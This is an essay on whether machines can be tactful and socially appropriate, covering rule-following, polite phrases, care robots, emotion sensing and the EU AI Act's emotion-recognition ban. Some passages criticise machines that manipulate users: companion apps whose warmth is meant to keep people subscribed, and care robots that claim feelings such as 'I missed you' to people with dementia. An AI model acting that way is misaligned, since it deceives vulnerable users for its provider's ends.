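Bellon and colleagues doubt that a machine could have tact. In their view, it can represent a rule and act on it, but it cannot refuse to recognise the rule as binding. Designers could add an instruction to copy a guest's mistakes, but this would be wrong if the guest was a child whose parents were teaching her to use cutlery. They could add an exception for children, but that would need exceptions too. Somebody always has to judge whether the rule was meant for the case at hand. A machine without that judgement will also keep following rules that everyone else has dropped.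 For example, a receptionist robot programmed in 2019 to shake hands would have kept offering its hand throughout the pandemic.

In an essay collected by Gransche and colleagues, the linguist Dietrich Busse shows how much a designer would have to write down. The designer must describe each behaviour, say whether to do or avoid it, and list the types of situation where this holds, the social groups that accept the rule, and the roles and ranks of the people it applies to.

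The example of the host who picks up the wrong fork for a guest's sake is a strong argument against lists of rules, but a language model does not work mainly from a list. It has learned from a vast number of cases, including many in which someone broke a rule out of kindness, so it may suggest picking up the wrong fork even though nobody gave it a rule about forks. The host also learned from other people that guests matter more than using the correct fork.

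Critics can still ask whose decision it is when a machine breaks a social rule. In 2022 Bellon and colleagues joked that an assistant with interests of its own might decline to look up the air quality, since it doesn't breathe. Chatbots now decline requests every day, but only within limits that their developers set. A host who breaks a rule at dinner can explain why and take the blame, but if a robot breaks one, an engineer who never anticipated the situation may have to answer for it.

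That is a reason to limit a machine's freedom, even if it could make use of more. The ban on revealing Ines's medication protects her because the robot doesn't reconsider it whenever a conversation seems to invite an exception. It seems sensible to give a machine some latitude in tone and timing, where mistakes usually do little harm, and to fix in advance what it must never do.

### Prediction without understanding

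The philosopher Klaus Wiegerling argues in the volume edited by Gransche and colleagues that more sensors will not enable a machine to judge what is socially appropriate. Sensors can record a situation in finer detail, but judging whether something is fitting belongs to an order of values, which Wiegerling, following the sociologist Georg Simmel, separates from the order of facts. People make such judgements as participants, with bodies and preferences of their own. A mourner who lowers her voice at a funeral may have buried someone herself, whereas a robot that lowers its volume has only matched black clothes and tears to a type of occasion.

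Machines mostly get the answers right, as GPT-4.5 did when it estimated Americans' ratings of everyday behaviour. This refutes the objection that a judge without a body or feelings must be unreliable, at least about common situations and average opinion.

Accurately predicting what people will judge appropriate does not show that a model understands those judgments. A theatre manager could learn from recordings which jokes make a foreign audience laugh, and predict the laughs very accurately, without finding the jokes funny or knowing why others do. The manager would probably make mistakes when the company tried new material. Tests on unfamiliar cases are therefore better evidence of understanding than a high average score. They are still not conclusive, because people can understand social situations in general and still misjudge unfamiliar ones.

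According to Gransche and colleagues, the linguist Verena Thaler argues that communicating in a socially appropriate way requires a complicated set of beliefs, expectations, wishes and intentions. Someone who apologises, for instance, wants the hearer to recognise that they mean to express regret. Thaler adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that it can be useful to explain a machine's behaviour as if it had intentions, without claiming that it really has them. She thinks such behaviour is social only if those intentions are complex enough. She leaves open whether current systems meet that condition, but expects later ones to.

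For some purposes, a machine only needs to have the right effect on people. Bellon and colleagues describe research that counts a person as respected if they feel respected, whatever the other party thinks. By that standard, a robot that knocks before entering could benefit a resident even though it respects nobody. Gransche and colleagues point out that this reasoning works poorly for insults. A person who feels insulted is upset, but whether the remark was an insult also depends on how the group understands such remarks.

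A machine's effect on a person is not enough when that person wants to be understood. Bellon and colleagues imagine a patient who finds it pointless to tell a care robot about their feelings, gives up trying, and eventually hardly develops such feelings or wishes any more. Current chatbots make it more likely that the patient will instead keep confiding in the robot because it replies so well, and that no nurse or relative will hear that anything is wrong. The book recommends that robots assist carers, above all with paperwork, and leave them more time to listen, which suits both cases.

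### Polite illusions

Critics call it deception when a machine says "I'm so sorry to hear that", because the machine feels no sorrow. They can add that it says this to millions of people.

Immanuel Kant defended human politeness against a similar charge. He admitted that polite phrases are often untrue, but thought they deceive no one, "because everyone knows how they should be taken". For example, a man who signed a letter "your obedient servant" was not offering to work for the recipient. Kant also thought that such empty signs gradually lead people to develop the goodwill they express. This may apply to a robot's users but hardly to the robot, so the defence of polite machines has to rely on his first argument, that polite phrases deceive no one.

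People know how to interpret the "Thank you" on a ticket machine, but a chatbot's words are harder to interpret. In her essay in the volume, Bellon observes that people judge speakers by how they speak, so fluent academic prose suggests years of training. This inference is unsafe now that machines can generate such prose, and she thinks people urgently need new habits for judging who or what produced a text.

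Knowing that a machine feels nothing is also not enough to interpret its behaviour. Customers see through a shop assistant's smile because they know what the assistant wants. Users of a companion app may know that it has no feelings and still not realise that its warmth is meant to keep them subscribed.

Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required providers to design their systems so that people are explicitly told when they are dealing directly with an AI, as the European Commission explains. This partly meets Kant's condition for most adults, but it does little for a woman with dementia who reads the notice in the morning and mistakes the robot for her sister by the afternoon.

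Her peace of mind may matter more than her being right, which is a good reason not to correct her every time, but it doesn't justify giving the robot lines that encourage the mistake. "Good morning, here's your tea" is harmless whoever she thinks is speaking. "I missed you last night" is false, and she may act on it, such as by refusing to go to bed because the robot will be lonely. Designers can keep the ordinary courtesies and leave out claims to have feelings. Gransche and colleagues similarly distinguish appropriateness as convention, which a machine can follow, from appropriateness as the recognition of another person, which it perhaps can't offer.

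Children pose a difficulty because they may know that a robot is a machine and still believe that it cares about them. Oliver Bendel and Sara Zarubica used the robot Pepper at a hospital in Bern to help children with type 1 diabetes, who have to estimate the carbohydrates in their food. The children practised on a display on the robot's chest, and Pepper responded to their answers with words and gestures. According to Gransche and colleagues, the test group accepted this, and it helped them learn and enjoy learning.

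That result doesn't settle whether the children thought Pepper was pleased with them. But "well done" can be true of a correct answer even if nobody is pleased, while "I'm proud of you" is true only if somebody is proud. A child who later finds out that Pepper felt nothing still knows how many carbohydrates are in a slice of bread, but loses something if they had thought Pepper was a friend.

### Losing or gaining practice

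Bellon and colleagues fear that people who rely on machines will gradually forget their manners, much as drivers who always use satellite navigation forget how to find their way without it. To learn how to behave, people need examples to follow, opportunities to try again and enough feedback to notice their mistakes. If a machine always infers what its owner means and never reacts to rudeness, the owner has no reason to phrase a request well or to apologise. Machines that reduce appropriateness to a number could also leave people less able to cope with ambiguity, such as when a host asks guests to stay but looks tired.

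One objection is that people can't practise on a learning system because it changes after every interaction. The same reasoning would imply that people can't learn from quarrelling with friends, since friends also change after a quarrel, but people learn a great deal that way.

The optimistic view, which comes from both Aristotle and Kant, is that people acquire virtues by practising them. A child who has to say "please" to a voice assistant might start saying it to everyone, and a shy adult could rehearse a difficult conversation as often as necessary. This works only if the machine reacts to bad manners, and a company anxious to please its customers may not want it to.

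The evidence for either view is limited and mostly indirect. The truffle buyers kept their cooperative habits with new partners, but all the partners were human. The children in Bern show that a robot can be a good practice partner, but they practised arithmetic about food. The test of the game *Traveller* measured how appropriate the characters seemed, not whether the players' manners improved.

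Heyselaar found no special politeness towards desktop computers, which gives a little support to the idea that people can drop their manners with machines. But she didn't measure how her participants treated one another. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people for months and observe them with other people.

If people learn manners from machines, a few companies will decide which manners they learn. Bellon and colleagues worry that the preferences of developers at firms such as Apple and Amazon could become fixed as proper behaviour around the world. Children who practise with the same assistant might all become more polite while customs it never learned slowly disappear.

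### What a considerate machine has to observe

Gransche and colleagues note that an assistant might have to listen all the time to avoid ever interrupting at a bad moment. If it is also to consider mood, health and status, it will need to watch faces and analyse voices, perhaps in somebody's bedroom, and store what it learns. Making its behaviour more appropriate therefore means collecting more information about people who may never have agreed to this, including the user's visitors.

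Dederich (2019), in *Alltagshelfer 4.0*, argues that tracking and monitoring devices in care presuppose an idea of normal behaviour and ultimately serve to make people conform to it. Suppose a sensor reports that a resident walks up and down the corridor at four every morning. Staff may treat this as a symptom, although he was a baker for forty years and has always been up at that hour. Dederich also lists benefits such technology could have, including preserving people's self-determination and reducing their fear.

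Even a critic may think that some assistive systems are unavoidable. Wiegerling (2014), in *Entlastung vs. Entmündigung*, wrote that an ageing society could not deal with its problems humanely without them, because it had apparently missed its chance to find enough staff. This argument supports machines that lift, fetch and remind, but it doesn't show that they must read people's moods.

Machines can make many considerate decisions with little data. Gransche and colleagues ask when a navigation system should interrupt a conversation in the car. The system would have to listen to judge how important the conversation is, but it already has the distance to the turning and could use that to stay quiet until the driver needs the instruction. A resident who presses a "not now" button gives a robot better information than a camera would, and nobody has to store images of her face. The problem remains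 for people who can't press a button or speak, who are also the least able to consent to being watched.

### What EU law allows a machine to infer

The EU's AI Act forbids AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed other parts of the Act but did not change that date.

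According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, legislators banned emotion recognition at work and in education because they doubted that it has a sound scientific basis and thought employees and students were too dependent on their employers and schools to resist it. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. In non-binding guidelines, the Commission extends the ban to job applications and interprets the exceptions narrowly: a therapeutic system has to be a certified medical device, and general monitoring for stress or burnout doesn't qualify.

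Biometric Update reports that under the guidelines, inferring from a smile that a person is happy counts as emotion recognition, but detecting the smile does not. This is almost the same distinction that the FASA model makes between an indicator and an observable. A robot may detect a smile anywhere, but in an office it is not allowed to infer happiness from it.

Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal but counts as "high-risk", so it is subject to stricter duties. According to CMS, for example, a call centre may use voice recognition to track its customers' emotions. The following table shows how the rules apply to a care-home robot.

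| What the robot does | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Infers from a nurse's voice that she is angry | Forbidden since 2 February 2025, apart from the medical and safety exceptions |
| Infers from a resident's face that he is sad | Legal, but the home has had to inform him since 2 August 2026, and the high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 |
| Detects that a resident is tired or in pain | Not emotion recognition |
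| Registers a raised voice and infers no emotion | Not emotion recognition |
| Infers from a nurse's typed message that she is sad | Outside the ban, because text is not biometric data |

The first two rows are hard to combine in practice because the robot meets nurses and residents in the same room. The guidelines discuss a similar case, in which a system meant for customers also detects employees, and prohibit tracking the employees.

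Inferences about traits other than emotion fall under different rules. Stephenson Harwood gives a system that groups visitors by age as an example of biometric categorisation, which people also have to be told about. A robot that slowed its speech for anyone whose face looked old would probably need such a notice. General data protection law applies as well. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a 2022 case, before the AI Act existed, in which the Hungarian authority ordered a bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded voices.

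It is less clear whether the ban covers intentions. The Act's definition of emotion recognition includes them, but the ban mentions only emotions. The Dutch data protection authority reads the ban as covering both. This uncertainty affects sociosensitive machines, such as an office robot that infers from someone's posture that they don't want to be disturbed. The robot is inferring a wish or an intention, and its maker can't be sure that this is allowed.

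The protection has gaps. The ban protects a care home's nurses but not its residents, who depend on the home at least as much, so the argument from dependence would seem to apply to them too. High-risk systems on the market before December 2027 are exempt from the new duties unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Enforcement has also been slow. About a year after the Act's prohibitions took effect, no authority had announced any action under them, according to an overview in the same series, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

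### Machines that make no social claim

Most of these objections are weaker when a machine doesn't imitate a person. Such a machine might announce "Tablet, six o'clock" in a neutral voice, without expressing sympathy or trying to read anyone's face. Nobody would mistake it for a person, and it would need little personal data. Gransche and colleagues ask whether it might be simpler for people to adapt to the logic of machines than the reverse, since machines would then be easier to predict.

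Becker (2006), in *Social robots*, wrote that robots and animated characters were built partly in the hope that people would communicate better with humanlike machines. Bellon and colleagues question this long-standing assumption and add that a socially skilled machine may only solve a problem that machines created. For example, a robot that serves coffee at a conference needs social skills to avoid interrupting the guests, a problem that would not arise if the coffee were left on a table.

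Some of the evidence favours plainness. Gestures made Pepper's errors more damaging, and people preferred direct, formal wording from robots. When engineers added a simple cockpit display of the computer's planned actions and its estimate of what the pilots were trying to do, the pilots accepted the system more readily and performance improved. The display used no polite phrases, but it did follow the convention that crew members tell each other what they are doing.

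People will still treat a machine socially even if its design is plain. Jochen Steil, a roboticist, and Arne Manzeschke, an anthropologist, argue in the volume that movement alone is enough to cause this. When a robot moves by itself, people suspect that it has aims of its own and respond as if it had made them an offer. A grey box on wheels that blocks a corridor will seem rude to the nurse behind it, even if it has no face.

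Plainness also has drawbacks for some users. The children in Bern enjoyed learning with a robot that gestured and talked, and a resident who can't see a display or remember what a beep means may need a machine that speaks in full sentences.

A machine can be considerate without making any social claim, though. A lift holds its doors open for someone on crutches because a sensor detects an obstruction. It has no information about who they are or how they feel, and it doesn't claim to be happy to wait. A delivery robot could likewise slow down near people, give way in narrow corridors and signal turns with a light, without saying anything about itself. Its designers would still need to work through the five factors to decide where and for whom it should wait, but they could make most of those decisions before the robot encountered anyone.
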